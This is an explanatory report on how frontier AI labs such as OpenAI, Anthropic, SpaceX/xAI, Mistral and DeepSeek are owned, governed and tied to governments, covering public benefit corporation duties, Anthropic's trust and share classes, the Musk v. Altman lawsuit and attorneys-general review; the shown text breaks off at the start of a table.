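# The governance and legal status of frontier AI labs with public or national roles

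## How a private AI company comes to have a public role

A frontier AI lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The other large American-owned labs are Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of the rocket maker SpaceX). Mistral is the best-known lab in France and DeepSeek in China. All of these are legally private businesses. Their shares belong to founders, investors, employees and, at OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation, and no government runs any of them.

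Governments still deal closely with these companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts for military AI with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests new models by agreement with their developers. In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, nobody could say clearly which body had the authority to decide whether the model should stay on the market.

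Frontier AI labs and governments depend on each other. A lab needs electricity, building permits, advanced chips and access to foreign markets, and governments can ease or block all of these. Governments want the best models for intelligence work and for defending their own networks. Anthropic's Mythos model shows how quickly these needs can bring the two together. The company judged the model too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations that look after critical software. Reports then emerged that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic placed engineers inside the agency. The Cairo Review argues that a lab that withholds a model on such grounds has already conceded the central premise behind state control. That goes a little far, because drug companies also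 sell products that they agree are too dangerous for open sale, and they stay private under heavy regulation. Anthropic's decision concedes that somebody has to control access, but leaves open who that should be.

### What "legal status" covers

A lab's legal status depends on who owns it, who appoints its directors, to whom the directors owe duties, which laws bind it, and who can sue it.

A shareholder's power to appoint directors often does not match the size of its stake. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the commercial company and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. Yet according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time.

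SpaceX achieves a similar separation in a more common way. Under the share structure in SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing a company makes with US regulators before selling shares to the public, each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. Musk controls Class B, which also elects a majority of the board. Based on the October 2026 share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report, Class B makes up about 39 percent of the shares and 87 percent of the votes. A government that bought ordinary shares on the stock exchange would therefore gain very little influence over SpaceX.

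Directors' duties matter only as far as someone can enforce them. Shareholders can sue directors who breach their duties to the company, and a state attorney general can act against a nonprofit that strays from its purpose. Customers can sue over a broken contract. Members of the public usually cannot sue a lab for neglecting its mission, even if the mission is to benefit humanity.

The laws that bind a lab depend partly on whether courts treat it as private. The US Constitution restrains the government, so a private company can refuse to publish a customer's opinions in cases where a public agency could not. The constitutional limits also apply to a company if a court finds it to be a state actor, a body whose conduct the law treats as the government's own.

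### The main legal forms

An ordinary corporation belongs to its shareholders, who elect directors to run it. The directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, which in practice means looking after the long-run value of the shares. They may give money away or turn down profitable work, but they must be able to defend the choice as good for the company. SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind) are all ordinary corporations.

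A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, and "public" does not mean that the government has any part in it. It differs from an ordinary corporation in its charter, the founding document, which names a public purpose that directors must weigh against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a balance among stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." OpenAI states the obligation more strongly, writing that a PBC "is required to advance its stated mission." Anthropic's wording is closer to the Delaware statute under which both companies operate, which requires directors to balance the interests but leaves them wide room to decide how.

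A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn money, hire staff at market salaries and own businesses, but it can't distribute its profits to owners. A charitable nonprofit must by law use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general do most of the enforcement. OpenAI began as a charitable nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Before turning that subsidiary into a PBC in 2025, it spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which an ordinary corporation changing its share structure would not have done.

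A government contractor is any organization that sells to the state, whatever its legal form. It can be a conventional corporation, a public benefit corporation or a university. A contractor must follow the terms of its contract and the rules for public purchasing, which cover matters such as security and record-keeping, but becoming one doesn't change its owners or directors.

A government-owned corporation belongs to the state but has its own legal identity and usually its own revenue. A standard example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 and which sells electricity across the American South. The president nominates its directors and the Senate confirms them. A government agency is part of the state. It has no shares to sell, the legislature sets its budget, and its head answers to a minister or a president. Constitutional limits and public-records laws apply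 to it directly. CAISI, which tests AI labs' models, is part of an agency. No leading American lab is a government-owned corporation or an agency, so the state has to influence the labs in other ways.

### Seven ties to the state

There are seven such routes, and each changes something different in a lab's position.

- A charter can write a public purpose into the directors' duties and give a trust or a nonprofit the power to replace them.
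- Charity law locks a nonprofit's assets to its purpose, which lets an attorney general contest a sale or a reorganization.
- Procurement makes the government a customer, with a customer's power to bargain over the uses that a supplier allows and to take its business elsewhere.
- Compulsion removes the right to refuse, as when the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US statute, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders for national defense.
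- Shareholding gives the state a claim on profits and sometimes votes; a golden share adds vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to the size of the stake.
- Public money, whether as subsidies, loans, land or cheap power, brings conditions with it and can leave taxpayers carrying losses if the company fails.
- Supervision gives officials knowledge of what a model can do, sometimes before its release, and with that knowledge a chance to object.

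A charter differs from the other routes because it ties a company to a purpose more than to a government. The state's role is to write corporate law and provide the courts. Charters are included here because a company's legal promise to serve the public gives officials and rivals a standard to hold it to.

The line between the other ties that a lab can decline and those that it can't is less clear in practice than on paper. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the DPA to compel developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His June 2026 order rejected any licensing of frontier models and set up a voluntary arrangement in which labs can give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives nonetheless believe officials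 expect early access and continuous consultation around major launches. If those reports are right, labs are less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. A company waiting for export permission or a defense contract from the same government has reasons to agree even though the order doesn't require it.

A government's ties to an AI company can also conflict with one another. S. Yash Kalash (2026), a fellow at a Canadian policy institute, warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that officials may hesitate to investigate an AI company or impose liability rules on it if their government holds shares in it. Kalash wants the officials who hold the shares to be firmly separated from those responsible for procurement, regulation and competition enforcement. The argument rests on incentives, and Kalash gives no example of a regulator treating an AI lab more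 leniently because of a government stake. But the incentive exists, since any fine on the company would also reduce the value of the government's shares.

### Nationalization and soft nationalization

Nationalization is the transfer of a company's ownership or control to the state. Britain nationalized its coal mines in 1947, when a public board took them over and the government compensated the owners. The transfer happens on a specific date, after which it is clear who is in charge.

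Soft nationalization is growing state influence over a company through contracts, stakes, licenses and appointments, without a formal transfer of ownership. Shareholders keep their shares and directors keep their seats, but the company comes to need a government's agreement for decisions it used to make alone, with no single date marking the change.

Writers on AI disagree about how far nationalization has gone, in large part because they define the word differently. Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on public contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes as early forms of nationalization, and concludes that "the nationalization of AI has already begun." The examples include the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel and OpenAI's reported talks about giving the government 5 percent of its equity. The Cairo Review surveys many of the same facts and finds the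 United States "not close to formal nationalization," with soft nationalization "already underway." The narrower definition is more helpful, because under Kalash's a fighter-jet maker that depends on Pentagon orders and needs permission for every export would count as partly nationalized, and there would be no separate term for an actual takeover.

The Cairo Review predicts that the United States government will become more involved in AI labs in stages. It would first gain visibility into their work through testing, reporting and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then make permission conditional, giving officials a say over risky releases or over who may use a model. After that, it would integrate labs into government operations, with classified development work and priority access to chips and power. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if these measures failed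 or a crisis struck, partly because it would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that no government could settle quickly.

The evidence for the first stage is solid, since labs already give models to CAISI for testing. The evidence for the second is thinner and consists mainly of the Fable 5 restriction, which was temporary and improvised. Classified work at the NSA, which belongs to the third stage, began before anyone had settled the rules for the second, so the stages are better read as kinds of control than as a timetable.

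China's government can already steer private AI companies through model registration, data rules, state-owned partners and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to seize one. According to The Cairo Review, it also has a reason not to, because a takeover could drive away the engineers who make a lab worth controlling.

### The labs in December 2026

The table shows the position of seven labs. "Control" means the power to choose a majority of the board or decide shareholder votes. This power does not always match the size of an owner's stake.

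| Lab | Legal form | Who holds control | Main government tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC with a nonprofit parent | OpenAI Foundation | Defense contract |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed on Nasdaq | A trust (board majority); founders (most other votes) | NSA use of its models; Pentagon dispute |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed corporation | Alphabet's founders, through extra votes | Defense contract |
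| SpaceX/xAI | Texas corporation, listed on Nasdaq | Elon Musk | Federal contracts |
| Meta | Listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through extra votes | Voluntary White House commitments |
| Mistral | French company, unlisted | Founders and investors; balance unclear | Sales to public administrations |
| DeepSeek | Chinese company, unlisted | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | State-backed investors |

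EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* confirmed in December 2026 that the foundation still controlled OpenAI after the company's first year as a public benefit corporation. Control of Anthropic, whose shares have traded publicly since November according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, is harder to summarize. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors, while a company owned by the founders casts 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

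SpaceX grew on large government contracts, and its merger with xAI put a frontier lab inside a company on which the US government already relied for other things. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as bringing billions of dollars of debt and little revenue to the merger. Meta's listed tie is the weakest in the table. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House, including internal and external testing of models before release.

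Mistral and DeepSeek are both sources of national pride, but their investor lists show why control should not be inferred from a company's nationality. President Macron has made Mistral a standard-bearer for French innovation, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026). 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) reports that the company installs its tools in public administrations as well as large firms. But the South Korean company Samsung led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September 2026, at a valuation that Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* puts above €21 billion. American, Asian and Gulf investors also took part, according to Boero's *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* (2026).

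DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, and has since taken money from the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that DeepSeek's round of nearly $16 billion in October 2026 also brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had secured personal control by leading the company's first funding round himself in June. The Chinese state therefore has money in DeepSeek while the founder keeps control, but Beijing also has ways of steering a company that don't depend on how many shares it holds.

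## How charters, trusts and share classes divide control inside a lab

Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek because he put his own money into it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to keep control away from their largest investors. OpenAI placed a nonprofit above its business, while Anthropic let a trust choose most of its board and later gave most of the remaining votes to a company that the founders own. In both labs the directors hire and fire the chief executive, so control depends on who can choose and remove the directors, and on who picks the people with those powers.

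### OpenAI's nonprofit and its capped-profit arm

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. It had no shareholders, so nobody outside could vote on its board. The sitting directors chose new directors and could remove one another by majority vote.

Donations didn't come close to covering the cost of computing. In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also owned the entity that managed the subsidiary, so the nonprofit's board also ran the business. Investors, above all Microsoft, bought a share of future profits but got no board seat. OpenAI warned them in writing to think of the money as something like a donation.

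### The removal and return of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company. On November 17 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this. Neither Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, nor the staff had a vote that could reverse the decision.

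OpenAI's directors had the power to remove Altman but could not make employees stay. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares would have valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

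An independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the directors, and did not trace it to concerns about AI safety, though people often describe the episode as commercial interests defeating a safety-minded board. A legal paper covered by Fortune (2026) treats the directors as "guardians" of a mission and argues that they hurt both the investors and the mission, since Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most worried about safety left. That argument judges the board by the outcome, which owed much to the directors giving staff and investors almost no explanation. A board with a better-documented case might have prevailed. Still, the board could do little with its power to fire the chief executive once nearly all the staff were ready to leave with him.

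### OpenAI since the 2025 recapitalization

In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalized, replacing its capped-profit interests with ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and Microsoft each received a little over a quarter of the shares, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent or so. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. In return it gave up its claim to everything above the old caps. The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined whether that was a fair price, among other matters, before they let the deal go ahead. Musk's lawsuit challenged the whole change of form.

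Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was slightly larger than the Foundation's, but Microsoft appoints nobody to the board. Its influence comes through its contracts with OpenAI for cloud computing and the use of OpenAI's models. The Foundation appoints the whole board and can replace it. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors, as the directors of the 2015 nonprofit did, although OpenAI's funding has changed completely since then.

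Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's business. If the Foundation voted to replace all the directors of the business, many of its own board members would be removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have, but that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has kept a few Foundation directors off the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board without a vote.

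Under OpenAI's internal rules, a group of staff assesses the risks of a new model, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release. The committee can then demand changes or stop the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this power in a memorandum with California's attorney general, so it can't quietly drop it.

The legal paper's author told Fortune that the people now guarding the mission are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023." That is right about the directors' freedom to act, since no electorate can punish them for using their powers badly or failing to use them. Staff can also still walk out, as they could in 2023.

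### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of share

In 2023 Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special class of stock, Class T. The stock pays nothing but lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. According to Anthropic, the number depended on how much time had passed and how much money the company had raised. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main innovation on top of an ordinary public benefit corporation, with Class T as the trust's foundation.

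The trust got its majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. One of its four directors resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's close reading of the charter then in force. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it hadn't, so in practice it had lost its majority. Under that charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties.

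The initial public offering (IPO) of November 2026 added another layer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
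| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. Class F has more than half of the general vote, so the founders choose all three. Before the IPO, private investors who held preferred stock elected one director. Investors as a group lost that seat, the only one they had controlled, even though the IPO brought in many new shareholders.

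Without Class F shares, Anthropic's seven founders would have had little say. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of the company. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4 percent, and all seven about 10 percent. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of that stake. With Class F, their votes stay the same however much stock they give away and however many new shares Anthropic sells.

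Anthropic's big outside investors have no general vote. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, all of it Class N stock. Both also sell computing power to Anthropic, whose contracts with suppliers cover matters such as when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner finds no sign that any supplier has used those terms to pressure the company. But Microsoft had a great deal of influence at OpenAI in 2023 without a vote.

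### How others can override the trust

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Because the founders helped choose the first trustees, the law scholar Kevin Frazier called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker.

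Until late October 2026, outsiders knew little about the powers of Anthropic's trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described a trust that could block important company decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. The documents support a weaker claim, since loops found that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but found no veto. The prospectus expressly states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees object to a plan, they can advise against it or replace directors. OpenAI's safety committee has more power over releases because it can stop one directly.

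The trust also lacks full control of its four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, gives the fullest account of the exceptions. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust names that person, or tries to remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of the employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a founder and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors there, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt, so Amodei can serve.

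That seat could decide a dispute between the trustees and the founders. Suppose the trustees want to dismiss Dario Amodei and the founders want to keep him. The founders have three directors. The trust has three it can replace at will, but it needs a fourth vote, which belongs to the designated director. If that director sides with the founders, the trust will try to remove the director, the committee can refuse, and the employees then decide. If the employees back the founders, the designated director stays and the founders win four to three. This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he says founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 and got their way by threatening to resign, whereas Anthropic's employees could vote.

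The founders' power also has limits. A majority of them must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, Lichtenberg reports, it votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which would give public investors real influence. The share disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days, and the founders can also give it up ten years after the IPO. Once the share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at one meeting.

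Class T has no end date. According to 凤凰网, the trust would continue after the founders' control ends, unless holders of 85 percent of the ordinary shares vote to abolish it or it withdraws with the board's approval. Any group holding a little over 15 percent could block a vote to abolish it, so the trust is close to permanent unless it withdraws. It shares power with the founders for the next decade or so and is likely to become stronger as they leave.

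### Founder control and subsidiary status

SpaceX has nothing like this, and nobody there can outvote Musk's Class B shares. If one person controls the votes, a public purpose in the charter lasts only as long as that person wants it. xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, with a public purpose in its charter, but had dropped that status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

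It would be harder for Anthropic to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC), because Delaware law requires the board to approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it, and the trust chooses most of the board. Delaware used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote for this change. Since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter requires more, and the founders alone hold a majority.

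Google DeepMind has even less formal independence than xAI had. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and owns all of it, so it can replace the lab's leadership or reorganize it at will. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more autonomous legal structure, partly modeled on a nonprofit. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks, and two years later Google merged the lab with its other main AI group. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, ultimately control the lab through the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, because they hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Outsiders who want to change what Google DeepMind does have to persuade Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising.

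### What Delaware law demands of a PBC's directors

OpenAI Group and Anthropic both have to balance profit against their stated purpose and the interests of the people they affect. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law creates this duty but makes it very easy to meet. A director satisfies it if the decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A board could pass this test whether it delayed a profitable model for a year on safety grounds or released it early to pay for safety research.

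Under the same section, directors owe no duty to the public on account of the public's interest in the company's purpose. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model may be able to sue the company, but can't sue its directors for balancing interests badly. Only shareholders can do that, and Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only the lesser of 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares.

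For Anthropic the difference is enormous. Two percent of a company worth $1.75 trillion, roughly its value after the first day of trading, is $35 billion. The alternative is $2 million, which at the offer price of $83 buys about 24,100 shares:

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{\$83} \approx 24{,}100$$

The law counts market value on the day of filing, so the number of shares required falls as the price rises. Zinner reports that the stock closed at $88.91 on November 20, a price at which about 22,500 shares would be enough. Several shareholders can pool their holdings. Going public therefore lowered the value of stock needed to sue by a factor of 17,500, and a modest pension fund or a well-funded advocacy group can now afford it. The trust could not qualify through its own stock, because its one share pays nothing and has no market price.

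OpenAI is unlisted, so the full 2 percent threshold applies. The 2025 recapitalization implied a valuation of about $500 billion, which made a 2 percent stake worth about $10 billion. Few holders other than the Foundation, Microsoft and the largest investors could reach that threshold, and the Foundation does not need to sue directors because it can replace them.

Getting into court is easier than winning a useful remedy. A plaintiff could realistically hope, at most, for a ruling that the directors failed to balance the interests at all, perhaps with an order blocking a particular transaction. Such a claim might succeed against a board that sold the company to the highest bidder without discussing its mission. A court would not choose a safer research plan for the company or decide how much profit it should give up. Damages are also unlikely. Delaware lets companies shield directors from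 damages for careless decisions, and under Section 365, a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Any damages awarded would normally go to the company.

The duty also protects directors from the opposite complaint, because an investor who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety has to get past the same lenient test. The main practical effect of PBC status may be to give directors a good legal defense if they want to put safety ahead of profit. It does very little to compel them to do so.

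Delaware also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Anthropic (2026) goes further by making its *Public Benefit Report* public, and it intends to publish one every year. In the report, the company assesses itself against five goals it chose, including that the technical problems of AI safety are solved and that AI's benefits reach everyone, and the trust adds a closing commentary. The law doesn't require an outside auditor for these reports, although a charter can.

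### Do Anthropic's own commitments bind it?

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, ranging from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also point to a promise the company withdrew in February 2026.

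Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause work on more capable models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. The February revision dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful set the pace. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, and it promised regular public reports on risk.

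Anthropic's argument is serious, but it applied in 2023 too, when the company made the promise and already had plenty of competitors. A commitment to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is hard, and Anthropic gave this one up as pausing was getting harder. Critics can also point to the prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. It is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

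The February decision faced no legal obstacle because the pause was in a company policy, not the charter, so the board could change it by an ordinary vote after consulting the trust. A lawsuit now would probably fail. Shareholders who sue on a company's behalf must have owned stock at the time of the decision they are challenging, which rules out everyone who first bought in the IPO. Earlier shareholders would have to show that no sensible person could have accepted Kaplan's reasoning, which would be difficult because many sensible people accept it.

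The trust's appointees held three of the six filled board seats when the board made the change, and they became a majority only in April. The trustees could since have pressed to restore the old promise or looked for directors who would. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, eight months after the change, it was still unwilling to pause alone.

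## Who can enforce a lab's founding purpose

Anthropic's board could drop its promise to pause because the promise was company policy and no outsider had a legal right to enforce it. A charity's purpose is much harder to drop. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which created it as a Delaware nonprofit, states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicates its property to its charitable purpose.

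### Why enforcement falls to attorneys general

Nobody owns a charity. Donors give it money and the state exempts it from most taxes, on the understanding that its assets will serve its purpose. The directors can sell those assets, but they must get a fair price and keep the proceeds in the charity. A charity's purpose doesn't require any particular structure, so OpenAI could lawfully own a business and sell shares in it. The legal questions are whether the nonprofit got fair value for what it gave up, and whether its purpose survived the deal.

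The people a charity exists to help are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to enforce its purpose in court, so Delaware makes its attorney general their representative. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charities that operate or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it answers to California's attorney general as well as Delaware's.

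Donors usually can't sue, because a completed gift no longer belongs to them. The main exception is a gift with binding conditions attached. A charity's own directors can often sue, and in California the attorney general sometimes lets a private person sue in the attorney general's name. Members of the public have no general right to sue, because any rival or disappointed supporter could then tie a charity up in court. But a breach may go unpunished if the attorney general does nothing, and attorneys general are elected politicians with many other responsibilities.

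No attorney general can enforce the founding purpose of Anthropic, which was never a charity. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company and large groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose in court, a role charity law normally leaves to an attorney general. He co-founded OpenAI, sat on its board until February 2018 and put his donations at $44 million. He first sued in a California court in February 2024, then filed a new case in federal court on August 5, 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of taking donations meant for a nonprofit and building a business that enriched them and Microsoft. Because he was suing as a donor, much of his case depended on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning they came with a binding condition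 on their use.

Musk sought $134 billion, according to The Decoder (2026), and shortly before the trial he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

The evidence on the founders' promises was mixed. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. A couple of months later Brockman wrote in his private notes that it would be a lie to profess that commitment if they turned OpenAI into a benefit corporation three months afterwards. But in early 2018 Musk himself proposed taking control through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary, or folding the lab into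 his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused. At trial OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the lab had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

These documents are strong evidence that the nonprofit form mattered to the founders. They are weaker evidence that Musk's gifts were conditional on it, because founders can make promises to each other without making them conditions of a donation.

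The jury did not get that far because on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours, it found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. A plaintiff has a fixed number of years to sue, usually counted from when he knew or should have known of the harm. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates for Musk's three claims as August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022 and November 14, 2021. OpenAI had opened its capped-profit arm in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it the same day and dismissed the case, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Lawsuit Gets Tossed In Under 2 Hours*. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot." Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit,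 the federal appeals court for the western states.

The verdict left open whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise or enriched themselves, and whether the 2025 restructuring was lawful. Musk was wrong to treat his accusation as proved when he wrote afterwards that "the only question is WHEN they did it", and it would be just as wrong to say that the jury cleared OpenAI. The verdict also does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. California's attorney general had declined to join it in April 2025.

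Musk was an OpenAI donor who also owned a competing lab, and OpenAI countersued him in 2025, alleging that he was using the courts to slow it down. His dual role shows why courts hesitate to let donors enforce a charity's purpose. But his lawsuit put OpenAI's directors under oath in public, which no attorney general had done.

### What the attorneys general secured

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plans on October 9, 2024, when OpenAI still intended to end the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI didn't need Jennings or California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to approve the change, so their main power was to object and ask a court to stop or undo it. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have been very expensive for OpenAI, because SoftBank, its largest new investor, could reduce its investment if the restructuring was not finished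 by the end of 2025.

In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the original plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings credits this to "engagement and prompting" from the two offices. They kept reviewing the new plan, and in September told the board that it was still "subject to review" (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, *Too Much Chatter?*, 2025). Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. In late October she said in a statement that she did not object, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The table lists the main commitments in the memorandum, which the California Attorney General (2025) published in full. Delaware's conditions largely match them.

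| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
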